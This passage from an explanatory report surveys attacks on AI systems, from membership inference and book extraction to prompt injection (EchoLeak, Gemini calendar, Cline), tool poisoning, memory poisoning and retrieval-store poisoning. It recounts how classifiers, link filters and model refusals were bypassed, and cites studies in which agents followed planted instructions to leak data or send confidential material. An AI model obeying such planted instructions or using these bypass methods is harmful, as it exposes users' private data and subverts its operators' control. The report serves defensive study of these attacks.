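B is more useful to a blackmailer, who needs only a few accusations that he can trust. An accusation from B is right half the time, while one from A is almost useless, even though A is right more often on a test with equal numbers of members and non-members (65% of the time, compared with 55% for B). Carlini and colleagues therefore argued for judging attacks at false-positive rates of 0.1% or less. By this standard, most earlier attacks did poorly, and the likelihood ratio attack was ten times as powerful.

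It also takes a lot of compute, because the attacker has to train the reference models. For large language models, researchers had mostly used attacks that need less compute, but these often did no better than guessing. Some researchers had reported good results, but their examples of text outside the training data were written after the model's training ended. An attack can score well on such a test by detecting that those texts are newer.

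*Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a strong attack would work. The researchers trained more than 4,000 models, with 10 million to 1 billion parameters each, on web text, and used 128 reference models for each attack. They mainly measured AUC, the chance that the attack gives a random text from the training data a higher score than a random text from outside it, which is 0.5 for guessing.

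When the researchers trained each model once through an amount of text suited to its size, as developers commonly do, the attack's AUC was highest, at 0.699, for a model with 85 million parameters, and only 0.553 for the largest model. Repeating the text made the attack stronger. Over ten passes, the AUC for a model with 140 million parameters rose from 0.573 to 0.797.

The AUC averages over all thresholds, so it is a poor measure of the confident accusations, which matter most. Of the 1,000 texts that the attack scored highest for the 140-million-parameter model, 713 were members. Random picks would have found about 500, because half of all the candidate texts were members. A real attacker would probably face a much smaller share of members and get more accusations wrong. Many verdicts also flipped when Hayes and colleagues retrained the model with the texts in a different order.

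These results suggest that membership inference is a modest threat to a language model that sees each text once. An outsider would do worse than Hayes and colleagues because he could not train 128 models on data like a commercial developer's. But the models in the study were small by commercial standards, and vulnerability did not rise or fall steadily with size, so the results are hard to extrapolate to larger models. They are also less reassuring for a bank that fine-tunes a model on several passes through a few thousand customer files.

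### Memorised text

Language models memorise parts of their training data, and an attacker can sometimes get a model to reproduce them, which is called training-data extraction. The standard test gives the model the first 50 tokens of a 100-token passage from its training data. The extraction succeeds if the model continues with exactly the other 50.

Hayes and colleagues applied a version of this test to the 713 texts that their attack had correctly identified. None was practically extractable, and even the easiest would have taken an attacker about 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance of success. An attacker can therefore detect that a model was trained on a text even when extracting that text is impractical.

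Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, tried to extract thirteen famous books from four commercial models in August and September 2025. They gave each model the opening sentence or two of a book and asked it to continue word for word. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 complied. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 refused, so the researchers sent up to 10,000 randomly altered versions of the request until one worked. Once a model complied, they kept asking it to continue, often hundreds of times, without supplying any more of the book's text.

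They counted only nearly exact passages of at least 100 words, which a model is extremely unlikely to produce by chance. For *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, their best runs gave these results:

| Model | Altered requests sent | Share of the book recovered | Cost of the continuation stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 258 | 95.8% | $119.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | None | 76.8% | $2.44 |
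| Grok 3 | None | 70.3% | $8.16 |
| GPT-4.1 | 5,179 | 4.0% | $1.37 |

GPT-4.1 stopped at the end of the first chapter, but the 4% of the book it reproduced came to about 3,200 words. Claude 3.7 Sonnet also reproduced nearly all of *1984*, *The Great Gatsby* and *Frankenstein*. A control test on a novel published in July 2025, after all four models had finished training, recovered no text.

Most of the other attempts recovered 10% of a book or less. Ahmed and colleagues had mainly chosen books that another model was known to have memorised heavily, so the results do not represent books in general. They also used different settings for each model and warn against ranking the models by these figures. But the figures probably understate what the models had memorised, because the researchers recovered more when they started GPT-4.1 afresh at each chapter and repeated refused requests.

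These results probably differ from Hayes and colleagues' for two reasons. The commercial models are likely much larger, and a famous book tends to be copied and quoted many times in web text, whereas Hayes and colleagues' model was trained on each text once. If so, a customer's letter that appears once in the training data is much safer than *Harry Potter*, though neither study tested private letters in a commercial model.

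When the extracted data is a book, the harm falls on the copyright holder, though anyone who just wants to read the book can pirate it more cheaply in other ways. Ahmed and colleagues note that in two American cases the judges found no compelling evidence that the models could reproduce substantial parts of the plaintiffs' works. A German court has ruled that the memorised text inside a model can itself be an infringing copy, but the ruling is under appeal.

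Ahmed and colleagues told the four developers in September 2025 and waited 90 days before publishing. Their method still worked on some of the systems when the 90 days ended.

### Detection and repair

Copying a model or extracting its data does not disrupt how it works, so accuracy tests will not reveal the theft. The provider's best evidence is the query log, because these attacks usually take many queries. Membership inference is an exception, because the attacker does most of the work by training reference models on their own computers and may query the target only once per record.

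A large number of queries is easy to notice only if they come from one source. Anthropic's February figures average roughly 700 exchanges per account, which would not look unusual for a business customer. The company says it recognised the campaigns by looking across accounts for repetitive requests aimed at the same few abilities. Query limits can slow an attacker, but when Anthropic banned an account, the resellers replaced it.

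An attacker can spread his queries over months because a static model's weights θ don't change, so he can combine equations collected in March with those collected in May. Fixed weights also limit what he can find, since a model that finished training in January cannot reveal a passport that the bank scanned in February unless someone puts the scan in a query. An agent can reveal it if it can reach the file through its memory or tools. The owner of a static model therefore has the best chance to protect a record before training, by leaving it out or by using a method such as differential privacy, which limits how much any one record can affect the weights.

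An owner can fix the weakness that allowed a theft but cannot undo the loss. Carlini and colleagues deleted the weights they took from OpenAI's models, but a thief would keep them. A bank whose model has been poisoned can restore an earlier version if it kept a clean one, whereas restoring a stolen model doesn't remove the copy from someone else's computer. If customer data leaks, the bank can issue new passwords, but it can't change details such as a customer's date of birth.

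## What changes when the system can act?

The attacks on static models all end when the model gives an answer. But an agent's software treats some of the model's answers as requests and carries them out, so an attacker who controls one of those answers can make the agent send an email, overwrite a file or move money, often without contacting the agent directly.

An attacker usually relies on indirect prompt injection, planting instructions in content that the system will read. The model then follows those instructions as if its user had given them.

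### From planted text to action

Suppose the bank's compliance agent is reading a regulator's web page about a new identity rule. A fraudster has posted a public comment there asking whoever processes the page to send the affected customers' passport scans to an outside address for verification. He has no account at the bank and cannot log in to the agent. He only needs to write somewhere the agent may look, such as a website, an inbox or a shared document.

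The agent opens the page because its task requires it. The program around the model then builds the next prompt by joining the developer's standing instructions (s), the officer's request (u) and the text of the page (d) into one sequence of tokens. The model's output is

y = f_θ(s, u, d)

and the fraudster has written part of d. A well-designed database program keeps commands and data apart, so that it never executes a name that somebody types into a form. A language model has no such separation. Inside it "there is only ever 'next token'", as the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) put it in a statement quoted in ITPro's *NCSC issues urgent warning over growing AI prompt injection risks*. The developer can put markers around the page and tell the model to treat everything between them as information only. But the markers and the warning are just more tokens in the same sequence,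 and training can only make the model more likely to respect them.

Next, the model chooses a tool. Developers train models to follow requests, and the fraudster's sentence looks like a request. If the model follows it, it outputs a call to search the customer database and, a turn later, a call to send an email with the scans attached. The program carries out both. The agent uses the officer's email account, so the bank's mail server accepts the message and logs it as an ordinary email from an authorised employee.

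The theft needs all of these steps to succeed, so its probability is roughly

P(theft) = P(agent reads the text) × P(model follows it, if read) × P(tools allow it, if followed)

If the agent opens half of the pages with planted comments, the model follows one planted instruction in ten, and the bank lets the agent email anyone, each planted comment has a 0.5 × 0.1 × 1, or 5%, chance of succeeding. If the bank's software blocks every route out of the bank, the last factor is zero, so the attack fails even if the model follows every planted instruction.

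### The first demonstrations

Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2023), in *Not what you've signed up for*, gave the first full description of this attack. Researchers already knew that typed instructions could override a developer's, but they had assumed that the attacker was the user. Greshake and colleagues pointed out that when a model reads retrieved text, anyone who can write that text can instruct the model. They compared processing such text to running a stranger's code.

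Researchers built a mock assistant on GPT-4 and an older OpenAI model, with tools for search, email, an address book and stored notes. They prepared all the content, so the assistant could not reach any real system. In one test, an incoming email made the assistant look up the user's contacts and forward that email to them.

The researchers also tested Bing Chat, Microsoft's search chatbot, by hiding instructions in the code of web pages, where a human visitor would not see them. One hidden prompt told the chatbot to learn the user's real name without arousing suspicion, but did not say how. The chatbot asked the user, played by a researcher, about his plans and his work. When he said he was a journalist, it asked whether he wrote under his own name. It later offered him a link containing his name spelled backwards, which would have sent the name to the attacker if he had clicked it. An attacker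 may therefore need to specify only a goal and can let the model work out the method.

Bing Chat also had a filter that ended the conversation when a user typed a known trick for evading its rules. The filter didn't cover what the chatbot read, so the chatbot obeyed similar instructions when they arrived through a web page.

Greshake and colleagues gave examples of attacks but did not measure their success rates. In one attack, instructions hidden in a software package could influence GitHub Copilot, which suggests code to programmers, but this worked much less well when the package was part of a larger application.

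### The same sentence in front of two assistants

The fraudster's comment can also reach the version of the bank's assistant that only answers questions, if the officer pastes the regulator's page into it and asks for a summary. The model might make the same mistake as before and list sending the scans to the outside address as a step the bank must take. But nothing leaves the bank unless the officer sends it, and she may well wonder why a regulator uses that address.

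If both versions read the comment and follow it 10% of the time, and the officer obeys such a false instruction 5% of the time, the answering version leads to a theft in 0.5% of cases and the agent in 10%, so the same model error is twenty times as likely to cause harm in the agent. These figures are invented, but the ratio depends only on how often the officer catches the mistake.

The size of the loss depends on what the program may do with the model's request:

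| Permissions | What the same mistake can lead to |
|---|---|
| Show an answer | A false instruction that the officer may or may not obey |
| Read customer records and show an answer | Passport scans appear in an answer that the officer reads |
| Read records and email only existing customers | One customer receives another's passport scan |
| Read records and email anyone | The fraudster receives the scans |

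An agent's permissions can grow without any change to its model. In May 2026, an attacker took about $150,000 in cryptocurrency from a wallet linked to Grok, xAI's chatbot. Bankr, the service that ran the wallet, let users move money by posting commands on the social network X. According to BeInCrypto's *How AI Was Tricked Into Stealing $150,000 From Grok Wallet*, the attacker first gave the wallet a digital collectible that unlocked its transfer tools. He then posted a message in Morse code, according to OECD's *AI Prompt Injection Exploit Drains Grok-Linked Crypto Wallet* (2026). Grok decoded it in a public reply, and Bankr's software treated the reply as an order from the wallet's owner. Bankr says it has recovered about 80% of the money. Decoding Morse is harmless in itself, and CryptoSlate's *Grok’s crypto wallet was just exploited by a tweet* blames the surrounding system for giving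 the model's output too much authority.

### EchoLeak

An attacker can steal private records through an assistant even if, unlike the one in the passport theft, it cannot send email. Researchers at Aim Security found a way to do this with Microsoft 365 Copilot, which answers employees' questions using their organisation's emails, files and chats. They named the flaw EchoLeak, and it is listed in the public catalogue of security flaws as CVE-2025-32711. *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025) gives the discoverers' account.

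An attacker sends an employee an email containing instructions. Microsoft had a classifier to catch prompt injections, but researchers got past it by wording the instructions as if for the human recipient and never mentioning AI.

Copilot must then retrieve the email, which it does only if the email seems relevant to a question. The researchers wrote one long email with sections on many common office subjects and repeated the instructions in each, so that Copilot would retrieve it for questions on various topics.

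When the employee asks such a question, Copilot puts the email into the same prompt as the organisation's own documents. The email's instructions tell the model to find the most sensitive item in the prompt and write it into the web address of an image. Copilot was supposed to remove outside links from its answers, but its filter missed links written in a less common format.

Finally, when the employee's browser tries to display the image, it sends out the address with the secret in it. Microsoft allowed the page to load images only from approved sites, but one of these belonged to a Microsoft service that fetched other addresses on request, and it passed the secret to the attacker's server. The employee did not have to click on anything, so the researchers call this a zero-click attack. The email also told Copilot not to mention it as a source.

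Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, note that Copilot could not send emails on its own. The model had no tool for sending data to outsiders, but data could still get out through web requests made by the software that displayed its answers. An engineer who checks only the list of tools would miss this route.

Aim Security reported the flaw privately in January 2025, and Microsoft fixed it on its own servers in May, before either published the details in June. Microsoft said no customers were affected, so EchoLeak is a demonstrated weakness in a product many companies used, with no known theft. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* reports that Microsoft rated the flaw's severity at 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database rated it at 7.5.

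Ravia calls EchoLeak the first attack of its kind on a major AI application, though his company sells protection against such attacks. In a post about *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’*, the programmer Simon Willison considers the attack an extended version of ones already seen in a dozen products. He attributes these attacks to a "lethal trifecta" of access to private data, exposure to an attacker's text and a way to send data out. The bank's agent has all three if it can read customer files, open public web pages and email outsiders.

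### The confused deputy

Ravia compares Copilot to a Unix program that runs with its owner's permissions even when a user with fewer permissions starts it. Such a program can become a confused deputy, which is a program tricked into using its authority for someone who lacks that authority. The term comes from Hardy's 1988 essay *The Confused Deputy*, about an incident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on its computers.

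Tymshare's compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the computer can run, could write debugging information to any file the user named. The engineers had also given it permission to write to a system directory, where it recorded statistics and the company kept its billing records. One user named the billing file for his debugging output. He didn't have permission to write to that file, but the compiler did, and it overwrote the records.

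Hardy explained that the compiler held authority from two sources, the user and the company, and had no way to specify which it was using. The engineers first added a command for switching between the two, but some programs soon needed more than two. Hardy preferred capabilities, which are references that both identify a file and carry the permission to use it. The user would have given the compiler a capability for his output file, but he could not have given it one for the billing file because he didn't have one.

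The bank's agent is in a similar position. The fraudster is not allowed to read passport scans but the agent is, and the database checks only the agent's permissions. Capabilities would help here too. If the officer gave the agent access only to the files of category A customers, a planted sentence could not make it fetch any others.

But the compiler's only confusion was about whose authority it was using. It took instructions from the user, never from the source code it was translating. An agent can mistake text it reads for instructions, so an attacker can misuse even the permissions that the officer was right to grant. If the agent has a capability to email category A customers, the attacker can still make it send one customer's passport to another. NCSC's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* describes prompt injection as the exploitation of an "inherently confusable deputy". The news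 site The Record reports that, in the agency's view, the traditional remedies for confused deputies do not apply to language models and the risk will remain. That seems right about the confusion itself, though limiting permissions can still reduce the damage.

### Ordinary tools and borrowed credentials

In tool misuse, an agent uses a permitted tool for a purpose its user did not want. The Hacker News' *Google Gemini Prompt Injection Flaw Exposed Private Calendar Data via Malicious Invites* (2026) describes an example that the security company Miggo found in Google's assistant, Gemini. The attacker sends the victim a calendar invitation with instructions in its description. Nothing happens until the victim asks Gemini about his schedule. Gemini then reads the invitation, writes a summary of the victim's private meetings into a new calendar event and gives him a harmless reply. In many company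 calendars, the attacker could see the new event. A permission check would not have stopped this, because Gemini is allowed to create events. Miggo published its findings after the flaw was fixed.

Tools that only read can also leak data. An agent opens a web page by sending the page's address to the site, and an attacker can have the agent put private information in that address. The security company Radware used this method to take data from a Gmail inbox through ChatGPT, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *New Zero-Click Attack Lets ChatGPT User Steal Data*. The request came from OpenAI's servers, so the victim's employer could not have seen it on its own network. OpenAI then stopped ChatGPT from adding anything to the addresses it opened. Radware bypassed this restriction by supplying a fixed address for each letter and digit, which ChatGPT opened in order to spell out the data. OpenAI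 fixed that flaw too, in December 2025.

An attacker can also take over the credentials that an agent or its surrounding software uses to log in to other systems. The security company XM Cyber found that people with minimal permissions on Google's Vertex AI service could take over powerful accounts that Google manages for its customers, then read users' chat sessions and the memories stored for language models. This attack exploits the permissions around the model, so the attacker doesn't need to fool the model. Google said the services were "working as intended", according to The Hacker News.

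In February 2026, an attacker seems to have combined injection with stolen credentials to install unwanted software on other people's computers. The target was Cline, an AI programming assistant developed on GitHub, a code-sharing site. In December 2025, Cline's developers had added an AI agent to sort the problem reports that users file there. Security researcher Adnan Khan found in *Clinejection* that the agent had broad privileges and that anyone with a GitHub account could exploit it until 9 February. The agent could run commands and edit files, and SafeDep's *AI Agent Cline v2.3.0 Compromised* explains that an instruction planted in a report's title was enough to redirect it.

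On 17 February, somebody used Cline's publishing credential to release an unauthorised version of the program. For about eight hours, installing it also installed OpenClaw, another AI agent, without asking the user. *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026) counts about 4,000 downloads, though some may be repeat downloads by the same machine. Cline withdrew the release and cancelled the credential the same day. It said that OpenClaw was not malicious, and found no evidence that the attacker had exposed users' data.

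A security advisory on GitHub confirms the unauthorised release, but the evidence about how the attacker got the credential is less direct. *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent*, a separate investigation, concludes that the attacker found Khan's test before Khan published it and used the same injection to steal the credentials. The AI Incident Database says only that the attacker "reportedly" used prompt injection and a weakness in the system that builds Cline's software. If this account is right, someone who was only allowed to file a problem report gained the power to publish software under Cline's name, and kept it for eight days after the agent stopped being vulnerable because nobody had cancelled the credential.

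### Deceptive tool descriptions

An agent's model learns what each tool does from a short description in its prompt. The tool's author usually writes this description and can put instructions in it. Suppose the bank adds a currency converter whose description includes an instruction to copy every customer email to an outside address. The converter may work perfectly, but the model can read the instruction at the start of a task and follow it using the bank's email tool, without ever calling the converter. Security researchers call this tool poisoning, although it changes no training data.

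The Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting AI systems to tools, lets an outsider supply these descriptions remotely. The agent's software connects to a program called an MCP server and requests a list of its tools. The server returns their names, descriptions and required inputs, and the software puts them in the model's prompt. If an outside company runs the server, it can change a description after the bank has approved the tool.

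The security software company Ox Security looked for such attacks in a study of 542,207 open-source components between July and October 2026. It found prompt injection or tool poisoning in 22% of the MCP servers it flagged as suspicious, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find a New AI Attack Path*. A more traditional warning sign, running code during installation or import, appeared in 16%. Among the flagged agent skills, which are packages of instructions for particular jobs, 26% contained prompt injection or tool poisoning and none ran code during installation or import. These percentages describe only the flagged components, so they do not show how common poisoned tools are overall.

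Customers may be unable to inspect an MCP server's code. Ox found that 67% ran on computers controlled by their publishers, where customers cannot check which code is running. It also found that 82% were already malicious in the first version it saw, so customers watching for changes would not have detected them.

### How injection differs from an adversarial example

Like an adversarial example, an indirect prompt injection is a crafted input that doesn't alter the model's weights. But the attacker doesn't have to keep changes to the input small, and can write instructions in plain language. Greshake and colleagues note that this takes less skill and money, and almost no knowledge of the model. The attacker can still use optimisation if plain language fails. In tests described in Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (2026), two automated attack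 tools succeeded on 33% and 69% of 560 practice tasks given to one small model.

The two attacks also exploit different mistakes. A classifier that takes an altered stop sign for a speed limit sign has misread it, whereas an agent that obeys a planted comment may have interpreted the comment correctly but followed instructions from the wrong person. More capable models therefore aren't necessarily safer. Ravia observes that the abilities that made Copilot useful also made it extremely good at following an attacker's complicated instructions.

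In many attacks on static models, attackers submit the input themselves, as spammers do with their own messages. In an injection, a third party plants the input, and an innocent user triggers the attack by asking an ordinary question. Some attacks on static models also involve other people this way, as when someone puts a sticker on a road sign that others will encounter.

An adversarial example succeeds when the output y is wrong, which a researcher can check by comparing y with the correct answer. An injection against an agent succeeds when it causes a change in another system, such as a new calendar event or an unauthorised software release. The agent's reply to its user may look normal, as it did with Gemini, so the researcher also has to check the calendar or the mail server.

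A company can sometimes block an injection without retraining the model. According to Reddy and Gujral, Microsoft's changes to Copilot included removing certain links and images from incoming material and, reportedly, adding an option to restrict Copilot's use of outside messages. These changes close the routes that EchoLeak used, but the model is still just as likely to follow a planted instruction that reaches it another way.

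## What changes when the system remembers and talks to other agents?

An agent without long-term memory loses a planted instruction when the task ends. The fraudster who commented on the regulator's page can therefore influence the bank's agent only in tasks where it opens the page before the regulator deletes the comment. But if the agent saves what it reads, the instruction can remain after the comment is deleted and affect later tasks that don't involve the page. If the agent also sends messages to other agents, it can pass the instruction on to them.

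### How an agent stores and recalls memories

A language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so an agent that works for months cannot carry its whole history in every prompt. Its software keeps records outside the model and adds a few of them to each prompt. Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026), in *MemoryDojo*, a test of five memory systems, describe this with two operations. Let M_t stand for the contents of memory after session t, x_t for the user's request and τ_t for the full record of the session, including what the tools returned. Before the session, the software retrieves some memories:

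c_t = ρ(M_(t−1), x_t)

After the session, it updates the memory:

M_t = U(M_(t−1), τ_t)

The update U varies between agents. Torres, Shrestha and Misra (2026) explain in *When Agents Remember Too Much* that an agent may save a summary, extracted facts, a sequence of actions that worked, or the original text. The agent also tags each memory and links it to related ones. Because τ_t contains the tool results, any web page or email the agent has read can become a memory.

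The retrieval step ρ usually works by similarity. A separate model, called an encoder, turns each record into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. The software keeps these embeddings in an index. When a request arrives, it computes the request's embedding q and compares it with the embedding m of each memory:

cos(q, m) = (q · m) / (|q| |m|)

The k memories with the highest scores go into the prompt. Real embeddings contain hundreds of numbers or more, but this example uses two. Suppose the officer asks about a family foundation's identity check, and the request has the embedding (0.8, 0.6). A memory about identity rules for foundations, at (0.6, 0.8), scores 0.96. A memory about re-verification deadlines, at (1, 0), scores 0.8, and one about office opening hours, at (0, 1), scores 0.6. If k is 2, the first two memories go into the prompt.

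This calculation does not include who wrote each record, so a false rule about foundations can score as high as a true one. The false rule has no effect while the officer asks about other subjects. The model's weights stay the same, and only the prompt is different.

### From insertion to activation

*Agents of Chaos* divides an attack on an agent into six stages. For a false rule in the bank agent's memory, they could go like this:

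1. Insertion: the fraudster writes on a public page that foundations' passport scans must also go to a "verification office", and gives his own address.
2. Exposure and selection: the agent opens the page one Monday while working on a different rule.
3. Interpretation and planning: the model takes the sentence for part of the regulator's guidance, and the agent saves it as a fact.
4. Activation and action: three weeks later, the officer asks for an identity check on a foundation. The software retrieves the false rule, and the agent emails the scans to the fraudster.
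5. Persistence and propagation: the false rule stays in memory for the next foundation, and the agent may pass it on to other agents.
6. Detection, containment and recovery: the bank notices, cuts off the agent's email access and searches the memory for everything that came from the page.

In the review, 31 of the 34 attacks on memories and retrieval stores activate when the agent recalls the planted content, while 52 of the 57 prompt-injection attacks activate as soon as the agent processes the content. These are counts of published attacks, so they don't measure how often either kind happens. But they do show why a test that ends with the session can miss a poisoned memory, as with the bank's agent, which did nothing wrong on that Monday.

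An agent can also store an instruction without ever acting on it. Leong (2026) tested this on 29 hosted versions of commercial models in *Injection-Execution Dissociation*. In the first of four sessions, the user asked the agent to find compliance rules in a document collection and save them. The collection contained a false memo requiring the agent to forward outgoing email to an outside address. After two unrelated sessions, the user asked the agent to draft a project email. Seven of the 29 versions sent the confidential material to the attacker in at least nine of ten runs, and another eleven did so in some runs.

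GPT-5.4, GPT-5.6-sol and Claude Haiku 4.5 never leaked the material in 40 runs each, but they rarely sent any email because the user had asked only for a draft. When Leong supplied the text and asked them to send it, GPT-5.4 leaked the material in all 20 runs, GPT-5.6-sol in 5 of 20 and Claude Haiku 4.5 in 6 of 20. They had appeared safe in the first test largely because they had little opportunity to leak anything. All the tools were simulated and the collection held only three documents, so the agent was almost certain to find the memo. Leong's figures are therefore weak evidence of how often a real agent would come across one.

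### Poisoning a memory from outside

In *When Agents Remember Too Much*, the attacker has no account with the agent and only sends email to its user. One email claims a colleague's address has changed. The agent saves the new address and later uses it when the user asks it to message that colleague. Across five agent designs and four models, the planted content entered memory in about 98% of attempts and influenced a later task in about 60%. Torres and colleagues attribute this to memory systems that tend to keep every interaction without checking it for security risks.

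When all of an agent's users share one memory, an attacker can also poison it by asking questions. *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* (Dong, Xu and colleagues, 2025) presents one such attack, called MINJA. It targets agents that save each question together with their own reasoning, then retrieve similar records as examples to imitate.

In one test on a medical agent, the attacker wants questions about patient A to return patient B's data. He asks an ordinary question about A and adds a claim that A's data has moved to B's record. The agent accepts the claim and saves its reasoning. He then asks similar questions, removing more of the claim each time. The agent keeps looking up B because it copies its earlier reasoning. The last saved records pair a normal-looking question with reasoning that leads to the wrong patient. When a doctor asks about A, the agent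 retrieves these records and uses the same reasoning to look up B's data.

Dong and colleagues tested MINJA on agents for medical records, web shopping and multiple-choice questions. On average, 98.2% of the attack questions led the agent to produce and store malicious reasoning, and the agent then used that reasoning to answer 76.8% of the victims' later questions. The second figure ranged from 57.0% on one set of medical records to 98.9% on the shopping task with GPT-4o. The attacker never accessed the database directly and only asked questions that an ordinary user could ask.

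### Competition from legitimate memories

In these MINJA tests, the medical agent started with four records in memory and the other agents with none, although other users' harmless questions arrived during the attack. Dong and colleagues varied the number of these questions. On one set of medical records, the attack success rate fell from 68.9% with 25 questions to 31.1% with 100. It stayed above 80% on the other two tasks they checked.

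Devarangadi Sunil, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents*, repeated the medical attack with six legitimate records already in memory, two of them about the targeted patient:

| Model | Success with an empty memory | Success with six legitimate records |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 62% | 6.67% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 52.94% | 0% |

A planted record matters only if it is among the k records that reach the prompt, and legitimate records on the same subject can displace it. When Devarangadi Sunil and colleagues raised k from 3 to 10, the success rates rose to 38% and about 27%. Their study used a single pair of patients and measured similarity by counting the character changes needed to turn one text into another. This method lowers the score of any record that mentions a second patient's number, so an agent that compares embeddings may behave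 differently. *SMSR* (2026), which proposes a defence against memory poisoning, derives the same diluting effect mathematically.

Legitimate records in an agent's memory can help protect it against planted ones, whereas Souly and colleagues found that extra clean training text hardly protected a model against a simple backdoor. But the protection in memory depends on how many records exist for each subject. A hospital may hold hundreds of records on a long-standing patient and none on one admitted this morning, so an attacker can target a patient with few or no records.

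MemoryDojo is a newer and larger test of the same question. Yang and colleagues ran an agent based on GPT-5.6-Luna through 155 sequences of sandboxed office, travel, banking and messaging tasks. They planted an instruction in a single tool result, then counted how often the agent carried it out in later sessions. In sequences that stayed within one kind of work, a plainly written instruction affected 8% to 21% of later tasks, depending on the memory system. An instruction that another model had refined for each memory system affected 9% to 46%.

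The researchers then filled the memory with about 50 sessions of ordinary conversation before the attack. The share of affected tasks fell to between 0% and 5.3%, but an agent using a memory system called Memora still carried out the attacker's instruction at least once in 45% of task sequences. With Letta, another memory system, the agent never did, although Letta had been among the most vulnerable systems when its memory started empty. A bank therefore can't judge its risk from the model alone, because the memory software matters at least as much.

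The bank could reduce the risk by having the agent save and retrieve fewer memories, but that would make the agent less useful. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) reports that the policies that help agents most on long tasks, writing and retrieving memories aggressively, also give attackers more opportunities.

### Poisoning a retrieval store

Many systems search a collection of documents, such as manuals, policies or web pages, and add the retrieved passages to the prompt. This technique is called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), and the collection is called a retrieval store. An attacker who can add a document to the store may be able to change the system's answers. *SoK* (Dehghantanha, 2026), a survey of attacks on agents, describes the result as silent corruption with a delayed trigger.

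Poisoning a retrieval store resembles both poisoning training data and poisoning memory. Somebody usually assembles the documents in advance, and many users depend on them, as with training data. But the software reads the documents when a question arrives, as it does with memory, so a false one can take effect without any training. The attack also works on systems that aren't agents. The bank's answering assistant has no memory of its own, but it would repeat a false rule from a poisoned policy library.

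*AgentPoison* (Chen, Xiang and colleagues, 2024) showed how an attacker who can write to the store an agent retrieves records from can get malicious records retrieved instead of legitimate ones. The attacker searches for a short trigger phrase that moves any request containing it into an otherwise empty region of the embedding space, then adds records containing the same phrase so that they fall in that region. Requests with the trigger retrieve the attacker's records, while other requests retrieve the normal ones. As with a backdoor in a trained model, the attack requires someone to include the trigger in a request.

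Chen and colleagues tested agents for driving, question answering and medical records. They added 20 poisoned records to a store of 23,000, four to a store of 10,000 and two to a store of 700. On average, requests with the trigger retrieved only poisoned records 81.2% of the time, and the attack had its intended effect, such as a collision, 62.6% of the time. The abstract reports an average success rate above 80%, which matches the retrieval figure. It also reports a poisoned share below 0.1%, but the share in the smallest store was nearly 0.3%. Accuracy on ordinary requests fell by less than one percentage point on average, so the store's owner would have little reason to suspect a problem.

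The attacker in these experiments could write to the store and inspect the encoder, although the triggers often worked on other encoders too. If the agent uses a public wiki, an attacker could write to the store by editing the wiki. A bank's internal policy library would be harder to write to, unless it imports documents from outside.

### "Summarize with AI"

Companies have already tried to write to the memories of deployed assistants. Some of their websites offer a "Summarize with AI" button that opens the visitor's own assistant with a request already filled in. The request asks for a summary but also includes a hidden instruction to remember the company as a trusted source or to recommend it first. In February 2026, Microsoft's security researchers reported in *Manipulating AI memory for profit* that they had found more than 50 such requests from 31 companies in 14 industries.

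The visitor clicks once and may get a good summary. If the assistant saves the instruction, it may favour the company weeks later, when he asks which accounting software to buy. He has no reason to connect the two events. The researchers counted attempts and don't know how many assistants stored or followed the instructions. The companies were advertising, but a fraudster could use the same method to make an assistant recommend a fake investment service.

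### Memory compared with training data

Data poisoning and memory poisoning both plant something now that causes a wrong result later. They differ in several practical respects, and retrieval stores usually come between them:

| | Training data | Retrieval store | Agent memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of writing | Perhaps 100,000 comments or more to get 250 documents collected | A few documents, if the attacker can get them into the collection | One email or web page, or a series of questions |
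| Need for training | The developer must train a model on the poison | None | None |
| Who is affected | Everyone who uses the model | Everyone whose system searches the store | One user, or everyone who shares the memory |
| Time to effect | Often months | The next related question after indexing | The next related task |
| Ease of removal | Often requires retraining | Delete the document and its index entry | Delete the entry and anything derived from it |

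Writing to an agent's memory seems to take little effort, but an attacker has to repeat that effort for each target. Misleading the agents of a thousand banks means getting malicious content to each bank's agents, whereas a poisoned model spreads the same false information to all its customers. Memory poisoning therefore suits an attacker with a particular victim in mind. The attacker also finds out sooner whether it has worked, and can try again with a different email the next day.

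Memory poisoning often weakens with time. In longer tests that mixed different kinds of work, Yang and colleagues found that in four of the five memory systems, the planted instruction affected a smaller share of tasks after 30 sessions than in the first ten. With Letta, which keeps some core memories permanently in view, the share stayed at about 15%. New records don't compete with a backdoor in a model's weights, though further training can weaken it.

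Once an engineer finds a false memory, she can delete it in seconds, which is much easier than repairing a poisoned model. Finding every copy is harder. When the agent follows a planted instruction, it saves a record of what it did, and that record can contain the instruction too. Yang and colleagues saw this with all five systems. In A-MEM, about 63% of the sessions that retrieved any of the refined poison retrieved at least one such copy. The model may also treat several matching records as an established practice. If the engineer deletes only the original, the copies can keep the attack going, and the agent may learn the false rule again if the source document is still in a retrieval store.

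Researchers have paid little attention to cleaning up after an attack. Of the 452 safeguards that *Agents of Chaos* collected, 14 repair a damaged system and two support recovery after an incident. One option is to restore an earlier copy of the agent's memory, but this also erases whatever the agent has legitimately learned since.

### From one agent to the next

Suppose the bank also has an agent that opens accounts and another that answers customers. When the compliance agent reports the false rule about foundations to them, they receive it as an internal message. Each may follow the rule, save it and pass it on to other agents. The fraudster's instruction therefore reaches agents that never open web pages, even though he wrote it only on a public page.

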